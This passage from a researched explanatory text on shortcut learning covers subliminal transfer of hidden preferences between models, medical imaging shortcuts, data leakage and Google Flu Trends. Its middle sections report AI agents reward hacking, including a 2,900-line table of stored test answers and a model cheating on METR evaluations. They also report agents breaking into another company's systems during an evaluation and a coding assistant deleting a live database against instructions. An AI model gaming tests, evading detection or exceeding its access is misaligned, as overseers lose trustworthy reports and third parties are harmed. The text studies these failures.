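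Ministral 8B showed almost no effect. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's preferred animal less often than the control did. The training also damaged Qwen more generally, since only about half of its replies to the animal question were valid answers, down from 99%.

Van der Weijden and colleagues tested whether the preference was detectable in the lists by training a logistic regression to distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from the control's. Its AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance. A more sophisticated detector might do better, but a filter that looks for suspicious numbers would probably miss most of the biased teacher's lists.

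One proposed explanation for the effect is that a model's weights link unrelated outputs, so an instruction that makes "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. Training a copy of the same model on those numbers would then make "owl" more likely. A model with different weights would have different links, which is consistent with Cloud and colleagues' report that the effect needs a shared base model. However, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found weak transfer between different base models.

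A related effect called phantom transfer does cross between model families. The teacher answers ordinary instructions, and filters remove any answer that mentions the teacher's preference. But later investigators found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, which people and language models could often spot. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that the words carrying a bias depend on which model wrote the data. Phantom transfer seems closer to ordinary slanted writing than to the number lists.

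### Whether the effect depends on the training method

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in the title of their paper that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It freezes each table of weights *W*₀ and adds a correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are thin tables of new numbers, *r* is the rank (the number of independent directions in which the correction can move the weights), and α scales the correction. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, a rank-1 correction has 2,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. Nief and colleagues found that preferences transferred best at a middling rank, and not at all when they trained all the weights.

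They also found that the effect depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. They fine-tuned Qwen on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified Qwen as ChatGPT. At rank 8, the fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers with that prompt, 13.0% with an empty prompt, and 0.9% with a prompt that identified it as Qwen. Testing a model with a different prompt could therefore miss the bias.

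Feng and colleagues dispute the claim about rank. When they tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student model with a rank-1 correction named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable (full fine-tuning). Penalizing large changes to the weights and training on more lists also strengthened the effect. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more lists than low-rank training.

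Feng and colleagues reported results for the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each set-up, so their figures show nearly the worst case. The pattern is still surprising, since developers use such restrictions to stop fine-tuning from changing a model too much. It resembles the Waterbirds result in which a strong penalty made an ordinary network rely more on the background. Feng and colleagues suspect that restrictions push the student towards simple solutions, and that "behave like a model that loves cats" is a simpler way to match the numbers than many small adjustments.

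Researchers continue to find the effect in new settings but cannot predict its strength. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found it in models that handle images as well as text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained student models on faithful paraphrases of ordinary text and found that preferences for two of five animals transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), preferences transferred in all eight kinds of new training task, but in summarisation a preference for whales transferred at close to 100% and one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

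Mistakes can also be copied between engineered systems, for example when one team reuses another's wrong friction coefficient. But the coefficient has a name and a value that someone can look up. A developer who trains a model on another model's output may have nothing comparable to check, although choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's would remove most of the risk from number-like data.

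### When passing the check becomes the goal

Developers often train and score coding agents with automatic tests, which run a program and compare its output with the expected output. The tests are a proxy for working software, and a program can pass them without working. Exploiting that difference is called reward hacking. It differs from the failure in CoinRun, where the reward was for the right thing but the agent learned something else.

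Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured it on 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents received a full specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, a visible test might sort records into groups and another might join two tables, while a hidden test did both in one query. The hidden tests added no requirements to the specification, so the researchers used the difference between the two scores as their measure:

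gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. On the hidden tests, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 points lower. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores, measured at the 90th percentile, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably help and sometimes made the worst cases worse.

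Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which was clearly not an honest attempt. Other agents built features that worked separately but couldn't share data, a mistake human programmers also make under time pressure. The gap is a good measure of how much a developer would overestimate the program by looking only at the tests the agent could see.

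Human reviewers find a similar difference. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had four open-source software maintainers review 296 code changes by AI models. Most of the changes had passed the automatic grader of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers were strict, accepting only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the grader. Across all the tasks, their approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

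Some rejections were for poor style and others because the change didn't fix the problem. Unlike human programmers, the agents couldn't revise their work after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tests can also wrongly reject good solutions. OpenAI points out that tests taken from real projects may be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular solution.

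Reward hacking can make a measurement almost meaningless. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating by this model at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The result depends almost entirely on how one counts those attempts:

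| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. The 11.3-hour figure could be too low because METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, and a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

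METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It would be more worried if a future model appeared to cheat much less because it had learned to avoid detection. The problem can also extend beyond the test, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. METR's investigation concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

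### Results that memory can't explain

However, the best models of 2026 can solve problems whose answers could not have been in their training data. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in its standard set-up. A model that could only repeat patterns from familiar games would have been unlikely to reach that score.

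The same model scored 99.9% on the same day in a set-up that included OpenAI's own software for managing the model's context. The weights were identical, so the extra 37 points came from the surrounding program. The score therefore depends on both the learned weights and the engineered software around them, and changing the software alone can change it a great deal.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If the theorems are new, the model can't have copied their proofs, although it may have combined known techniques, as mathematicians do. Many manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

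A reader of a Lean proof doesn't need to know how the network found the proof, or whether the network used a bag of heuristics, because the proof is a written argument with stated assumptions. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. But much of Rudin's objection doesn't apply to an unreadable system that produces work people can read and check. Most uses of AI don't have a checker this good, as the coding tests illustrate.

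Solving a hard problem once is also different from solving ordinary ones every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed measures from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to study the difference. One of them is consistency. They run each task several times, work out the share of successes *p*, and average the following quantity over all tasks:

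(2*p* − 1)²

Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of attempts. One always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, so *p* is 1 or 0 for every task and its consistency is 1. The other succeeds 80% of the time on every task, so *p* is always 0.8 and its consistency is 0.36. An ordinary benchmark reports the same accuracy for both, but the first agent's owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

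The researchers also measured whether agents coped with reworded instructions, reordered data and faulty tools, and whether their stated confidence matched their success rate. Across 15 models released over two years, reliability improved only slightly, much less than accuracy. All of those models are older than GPT-6 Astra. The overall score also depends partly on things many users won't care about, such as whether an agent takes the same steps each time.

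An agent with access to a company's records may not get a second attempt after a mistake, whereas a mathematician can discard failed proofs until one passes the proof checker Lean. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They keep safety out of their overall score because averaging it in would make an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% look almost perfect.

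## Audits of trained models and reviews of published ones

An auditor starts with a finished model and a good test score and, unlike an experimenter who has planted a watermark, must work out which features of the input produced that score. The auditor can use attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output, or change a suspected cue and see whether the output changes. Other options are to test the model on data from elsewhere or, if the model is simple enough, read the fitted function. Attribution is good at suggesting a shortcut but poor at proving one, so careful auditors combine it with another method.

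### A photographer's mark

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tested a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier on it. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches of a picture with hand-designed measurements and adds them up with fitted weights. The two looked equally good at recognising horses. In the longer preprint, their average precision was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier. Average precision measures how reliably a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one.

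The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that divides a classifier's score among the pixels. It starts from the output and works backwards. Each unit *j* passes its share of the score, *Rⱼ*, to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

*Rᵢ* = Σⱼ (*zᵢⱼ* / Σₖ *zₖⱼ*) *Rⱼ*

Here *zᵢⱼ* is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*. If a unit with a share of 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second. The pixels' shares therefore add up to the whole score, and colouring each pixel by its share gives a heatmap.

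The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright mark. Nobody had noticed the marks in almost a decade of using the collection. When the researchers erased the mark from a horse picture, the classifier no longer found a horse. When they pasted the mark onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Erasing the mark hardly changed the network's answers.

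The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats by the water under them, and labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the network's lower reliance on such cues partly to its earlier training on ImageNet, a far larger and more varied dataset. This gives some support to Sutton's side of the argument about scale.

But the network had a shortcut too. It accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled out the others by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes the filling was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories, but they noticed this only when they grouped similar heatmaps with SpRAy, the method that Delzer and Bender later tried on planted shortcuts. They confirmed it by filling the borders differently, which strongly affected the output.

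### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

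A neural network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The score on the mixture was higher than on either part because the network could also use the difference between the hospitals.

AUROC is the probability of ranking a random pneumonia case above a random other case. In the pooled data, 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other images came from the NIH. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs showed, would order about 73% of such pairs correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and each of these ties counts as half. The rule's AUROC would therefore be about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured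 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to tell the hospitals apart, and it identified over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images correctly. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated emergency department images from ward images without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with the colours inverted, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A model trained only on one hospital's images can therefore still use the department to predict pneumonia.

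To test whether a pneumonia detector would use such differences, the researchers drew five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of these cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
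| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the detector scored on held-out data from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to score in Indiana. A developer who chose among these five detectors by their held-out scores would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

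The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. In the main experiment, performance fell significantly in three of five comparisons between old and new hospitals, and both exceptions were in Indiana. The network trained on both hospitals also had the highest score in Indiana of the three networks compared. More varied data may have helped it more than the hospital shortcut hurt it, though the figures are too uncertain to confirm this.

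### Detectors for COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They had few images of infected patients and usually took those of uninfected people from a different source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what they relied on. The positive images were 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

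The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images instead. They expected fewer shortcuts there because one research team had published both the positive and negative images, all from one region. These networks also did well on their own source and poorly on the other.

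DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the gap. It was just as large in simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network. It also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the edges of the image and arrows drawn on it. So the researchers swapped the markers between X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the uninfected patient, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the infected patient, dividing the odds by about 280. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. The researchers also made 1,000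 similar changes with random patches of the same size, and at most four of these had as large an effect.

External validation exposed part of the problem, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it can miss the rest. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in both collections, so a network could use it in both. Networks could also learn to detect a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back, and could still do so at hospitals they had not trained on. If one sex is infected more often everywhere, a detector can use patients' sex to score above chance at any hospital without examining the lungs.

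Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A network that learned to detect the tube might do well at many hospitals, since they all use chest tubes, but miss untreated patients in the emergency department. Ordinary hospital records would not expose this failure unless someone tested untreated patients separately.

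### Diets and unlabelled images

Medical images contain so much incidental information that a network can use them to predict things of no medical interest. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research*, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* notes that even these predictions came with heatmaps, and argues that the tasks should have been impossible for a model with real understanding.

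Predictions about eating beans from knee X-rays were better than chance. A knee X-ray can contain clues to the patient's sex and age and to the clinic that took it, all of which can be related to diet. The only mistake would be to conclude that beans leave a trace in the knee. If the target had been more plausible, such as a diet that doctors suspect of harming joints, the same result could easily have been mistaken for a discovery.

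Models trained without labels also learn shortcuts. In *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) audited models that learn to represent similar images in similar ways, and models that detect unusual-looking products on a factory line. A medical model judged X-rays to be similar partly by the text printed on them. A detector of faulty products relied on fine pixel noise, and missed more faults when a different method of resizing the images smoothed the noise away. Developers often build several products on one image-representation model, and each product may inherit its shortcuts.

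### The asthma rule

The best-known case of auditing a model by reading it involves tables of patient records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s American project that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the project had also trained a program that learns readable rules from the same data, and according to one of those rules, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

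Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors usually sent patients with both straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death therefore described the records correctly, but a hospital that used it to send people with asthma home would have removed the treatment that made it true. In Pearl's terms, the rule was right about the probability of death given asthma but badly wrong about the probability of death under an intervention that sends the patient home.

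The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, which would have improved its score on a held-out test. External validation wouldn't have exposed the problem either, since other hospitals also treat asthma patients intensively. The project members could have corrected the network for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that no readable rule had revealed. They chose logistic regression instead, even though it was less accurate.

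Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that is almost as flexible as a black box. It calculates

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Each *fⱼ* is a fitted curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The last sum contains a limited number of terms for pairs of features, each of which a doctor can view as a small coloured map. On 14,199 patients with 46 features each, the model had an AUROC of 0.858, slightly above the 0.846 of random forests, the method Breiman had favoured. This agrees with Rudin's claim that people working with tabular data rarely have to choose between accuracy and readability.

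The asthma effect appeared again, this time in a graph where patients with asthma had a lower risk. A history of chest pain also seemed protective, probably for the same reason. Because the model adds its terms, a doctor can correct one without changing the others. If the asthma term were −0.4, a patient with asthma whose other features imply a 10% risk of death would get a predicted risk of 6.9%. Setting the term to zero would restore the 10%, and a doctor who thinks asthma adds to the risk could make the term positive.

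Leaving the asthma column in during training lets the asthma term absorb asthma's effect, and the doctor can then remove the term. Deleting the column before training would be less reliable, because the model would assign part of the effect to features that often accompany asthma, much as Amazon's hiring tool used the names of women's colleges in place of applicants' names.

The case supports Rudin, with some conditions. A reader could see that the graph was wrong only by knowing how hospitals treat asthma. Someone with less medical knowledge might have mistaken the error for a finding. The records also contain too few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment to give the right value for the corrected term, so the doctor has to supply it. The edited model will then look slightly worse on held-out records.

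For images, the closest equivalent is a concept bottleneck. The network first predicts features that experts have named, then uses only those features to reach its answer, so an expert can correct a wrong intermediate step. Lee and colleagues cite work on knee arthritis in which such corrections significantly improved the results. However, experts must choose the features in advance, and the features don't transfer easily to other tasks.

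### How an audit can mislead

*Mask of Truth* describes tests in which researchers hid parts of medical images from neural networks. With chest X-rays, the scores under different masks gave strong evidence of shortcuts. With photographs of the eye, which doctors use to look for glaucoma, the scores gave no sign of one. Heatmaps of the regions the networks relied on didn't settle whether they used shortcuts, because a network can rely on the correct region and still use the wrong feature within it. For example, a bright patch on the heatmap over the optic nerve is compatible with both a sign of disease and an anatomical difference between groups of patients.

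Some heatmaps barely depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that several popular attribution methods still produced much the same heatmaps. These mostly traced the edges of objects, which made them look convincing because people expect a classifier to attend to objects.

Lee and colleagues repeat the complaint that heatmaps often give researchers intuitions but no falsifiable claims. In the horse and COVID-19 audits, the researchers avoided this problem by using each heatmap to predict what would happen if they moved a mark. DeGrave and colleagues call explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their results support moving marks more strongly than they support heatmaps, because the heatmaps highlighted the lungs often enough that seeing only a few could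 reassure a doctor.

Researchers have hoped for more from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If one entry meant "watermark", an auditor could find the shortcut by browsing the dictionary. According to Lee and colleagues, though, the entries depend on the autoencoder's training data, and changing one entry does not have the same effect on every input. Several entries can also seem to control the same behaviour.

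Comparisons with simpler tools have also been disappointing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers built on the dictionary entries had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes, including when the data shifted. The autoencoders revealed some spurious correlations, but simple baselines found them just as well. These results are for language models, and better dictionaries may do more, but for now an auditor would lose little by using the simpler tools.

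### Information that a model has but may not use

As with planted shortcuts, a network may encode a feature without relying on it, so the fact that a network can easily identify the hospital from an X-ray doesn't show that a pneumonia detector uses it. Zech's experiment with different pneumonia rates gave much better evidence that detectors use the hospital, because their scores were higher when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise patients' sex in X-rays from new hospitals, but not that their COVID-19 detectors relied on it.

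The distinction matters more now that developers adapt foundation models, large pretrained networks that serve many purposes. Such a model turns each X-ray into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use in place of the image. *SHORTKIT-ML* offers tools for detecting shortcuts in these embeddings, and notes that researchers can recover demographic attributes from them even when those attributes have no direct clinical relevance. Developers should treat this as a warning, but a tool built on the embedding may not use the demographic information, and removing it could also remove useful medical information.

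*RoentMod* tests more directly what a model uses to make its predictions. Its program takes a normal chest X-ray and adds the signs of a single disease. The researchers give both versions to an existing model and check whether its predictions for other diseases change too. Adding one disease often raised the predicted probability of others, which suggests that the models partly rely on diseases occurring together. Even a model that the researchers had trained with such edited images rated pneumonia more likely after they added edema, or fluid in the lungs.

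Some of this may be reasonable. Fluid and pneumonia can both make the lungs look cloudy, so a careful radiologist might also raise the probability of one after seeing the other. The edited images also come from a learned system, which may add more than the intended disease. Editing a copyright mark has neither problem, so the horse audit is still among the cleanest.

### How common the problem is

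Individual audits show what can go wrong. The best-known source that gives an idea of how often is a review of COVID-19 prediction models, updated repeatedly during the pandemic. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review covered 232 published models and rated almost all of them at high or unclear risk of bias.

In judging "bias", the reviewers assessed whether a study's methods could make its model look better than it was, for instance because the study included unsuitable patients or analysed the data poorly. They did not test the models for shortcuts. The 232 models also included ordinary regression formulas that any doctor could read, so a study can evidently have bad methods even when its model is readable.

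In *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Using Machine Learning to Detect and Prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies that applied machine learning to chest images. Their search found 2,212 studies, of which 415 passed an initial screening and 62 passed a check of quality and documentation. They concluded that none of the 62 had produced a model of potential clinical use.

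*Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* reports that most published papers took their images of uninfected people from a collection of patients aged one to five. A network could then score well by telling adults from small children. Readers could spot this flaw from the description of the data, without access to the network.

*Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* reproduced the very high scores that others had reported, but only when the training and test images came from the same collection. Performance was much lower when they came from different collections. Fine-tuning the network on radiologists' descriptions of what the images showed made its performance more consistent and, on the collection most like clinical practice, much closer to that of the radiologists. Using labels closer to the visible signs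 of disease seems to have made shortcuts less useful to the network.

Research practice has improved less since then than one might expect. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies published up to August 2026. Only 24.5% had confirmed independent external validation, and 1.4% reported on calibration (whether a stated 20% risk comes true 20% of the time) or on uncertainty. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found separate results for different groups of patients in 7.3% of 275 records. A model may be sound even if its paper omits these tests, but readers can't tell that from the paper.

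### Data leakage

Data leakage, a separate problem from shortcuts, can also make a held-out test worthless. It occurs when information that will be missing in real use gets into the training or test data. For example, if one patient has ten X-rays and a developer divides the images at random, some will probably land in the training set and others in the test set, and the network can score well by recognising the patient. Zech and DeGrave avoided this by keeping all of a patient's images together wherever the records identified patients. A feature can also leak the answer, as when a model predicts high blood pressure from inputs that include blood-pressure drugs.

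Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of such errors in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*. They found 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and a later update raised the count to 648 in 30 fields. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, in which several papers had reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared.

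Leakage can therefore make learned systems look better than simpler ones when they are not, which is a reason to distrust some of the literature that favours them. A shortcut, by contrast, passes a test that is valid for the data at hand. In practice the two overlap. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* describes neural networks that seemed to have learned how strongly drugs bind to proteins. Control calculations showed that they were largely recalling similar drugs from the training data, which worked because similar drugs often bind with similar strength.

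*Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* makes a similar criticism of programs meant to identify mutations that cause cancer. These programs mostly recognised the genes in which such mutations are common. Researchers usually guard against leakage by keeping similar genetic sequences out of the test set, but this doesn't remove the clue that the gene provides.

### Which models get audited

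None of these figures measures the share of models in general that use shortcuts, because auditors choose models they suspect, and a discovered shortcut makes a better paper than a clean result. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* tabulates cases from medicine, language, finance and several other areas, and concludes that the problem is fundamental to how people build AI. The table shows that shortcuts occur in many fields, but not how common they are in any of them, because it leaves out the models in which auditors found no shortcuts.

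Kapoor and Narayanan's total includes only papers that someone re-examined, so the true number of affected papers is probably higher, and the share of all papers affected is unknown. The COVID-19 reviews come closer to giving a rate because the reviewers tried to find every study, but they cover research done in a hurry with unusually bad data. Roberts and colleagues had also excluded 353 of their 415 studies, so the remaining 62 were, if anything, the better documented ones.

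Xu and colleagues kept records that mentioned a trial, a real implementation, a cost study or a review of earlier work, and set aside 905 others, including some whose main strength was external validation. Their sample therefore overrepresents mature work but may underrepresent external validation. Commercial models that nobody outside the company has examined appear in none of these counts. To estimate how often models rely on shortcuts, researchers would have to draw a random sample of models in use and alter the same kinds of cue in each, whether or not anyone suspected a problem.

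## Deployed predictors that lost accuracy: flu and sepsis

People can compare a deployed model's predictions with what happened, even if they can't see inside the model. Outsiders have done this at length for two systems. Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both did well in their developers' tests but much worse in use.

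### Picking flu terms out of 50 million searches

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, reports every week what share of doctor visits are for flu-like illness, but its figures arrive one to two weeks late. Google's engineers wanted an estimate within a day. They counted how often people in each region typed each of the 50 million most common search queries, and fitted a formula with one input:

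ln(*I*/(1 − *I*)) = α ln(*Q*/(1 − *Q*)) + error

*I* is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of searches that use the query, and α is the fitted number. The engineers chose the queries without using any knowledge of flu. They tried every query separately in nine regions, which took 450 million fits, and ranked the queries by how well they matched weeks kept out of the fit. Adding together the top 45 queries gave the best results.

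The training data had 1,152 points, 128 weeks for each of nine regions, but contained much less information than that suggests, because all the points came from four winters and flu tends to rise in every region at around the same time. Suppose 50,000 queries, one in a thousand, are more common in winter. Four winters can be ranked by severity in 24 ways, so about 2,000 of those queries would rank them correctly by chance. The top 100 included queries about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. Favouring queries that fitted all nine regions helped to remove those that matched flu in only some regions by chance, but not those that follow winter everywhere.

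The finished formula was then tested on 42 later weeks, from 2007 and 2008, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But those weeks contained another ordinary winter flu season, and the CDC had supplied no figures for the rest of the year. The test therefore couldn't show whether the formula was tracking flu or partly tracking winter.

### Too low in 2009, too high from 2011

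Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 H1N1 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) described the original version as "part flu detector, part winter detector". Google's engineers updated the formula in 2009.

The updated version later overestimated flu instead, by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season. At one point in the next season, its estimate was more than double the CDC's. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

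Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to Google's search engine led to the two years of overestimates, which seasonal queries don't easily explain. In June 2011 Google announced that it had begun suggesting additional searches, so someone looking up flu might be prompted to look up flu treatments. In February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms such as fever would return possible diagnoses. Both changes would lead the same number of sick people to make more flu-related searches. Many people instead blamed alarming news coverage, which can make healthy people search for flu, but Lazer and colleagues point out that the same version of Google Flu Trends had handled earlier flu scares.

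This explanation fits the timing, but Google never published the 45 queries, so outsiders couldn't test it directly. Lazer and colleagues used a public Google tool to find searches that had tracked the system's estimates. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely followed the system's errors. If Lazer and colleagues are right, the main cause was a distribution shift that Google created by improving another product.

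Google's engineers had warned in writing from the start that panic or a drug recall could cause false alarms, and that the system should not replace official surveillance. But nobody corrected the estimates when the errors began to repeat. One week's error predicted the next week's, so even a simple automatic correction would have helped.

Lazer and colleagues compared the system with a simple statistical model that used only old CDC figures and the time of year. They also tried combining the two.

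| Estimate | Average error, in percentage points of doctor visits |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures and season | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Estimates based on three-week-old CDC figures were more accurate than Google's estimates based on searches. A model combining the two did best, so the searches did contain useful information. Neither the CDC-based model nor the combined one explicitly represented how flu spreads. Both were fitted to past data, as Google's was, but they kept receiving new measurements of flu levels, while Google's formula relied on a fixed link between searches and illness.

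Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015. The CDC now runs FluSight, a project in which many research teams submit weekly forecasts with stated uncertainty, mainly of US hospital admissions for flu. Some teams use equations for how infection spreads, and others fit patterns from past seasons. The CDC combines their forecasts and also compares them with a baseline that repeats the latest figure. This comparison would have exposed the problems with Google Flu Trends early.

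### The first Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

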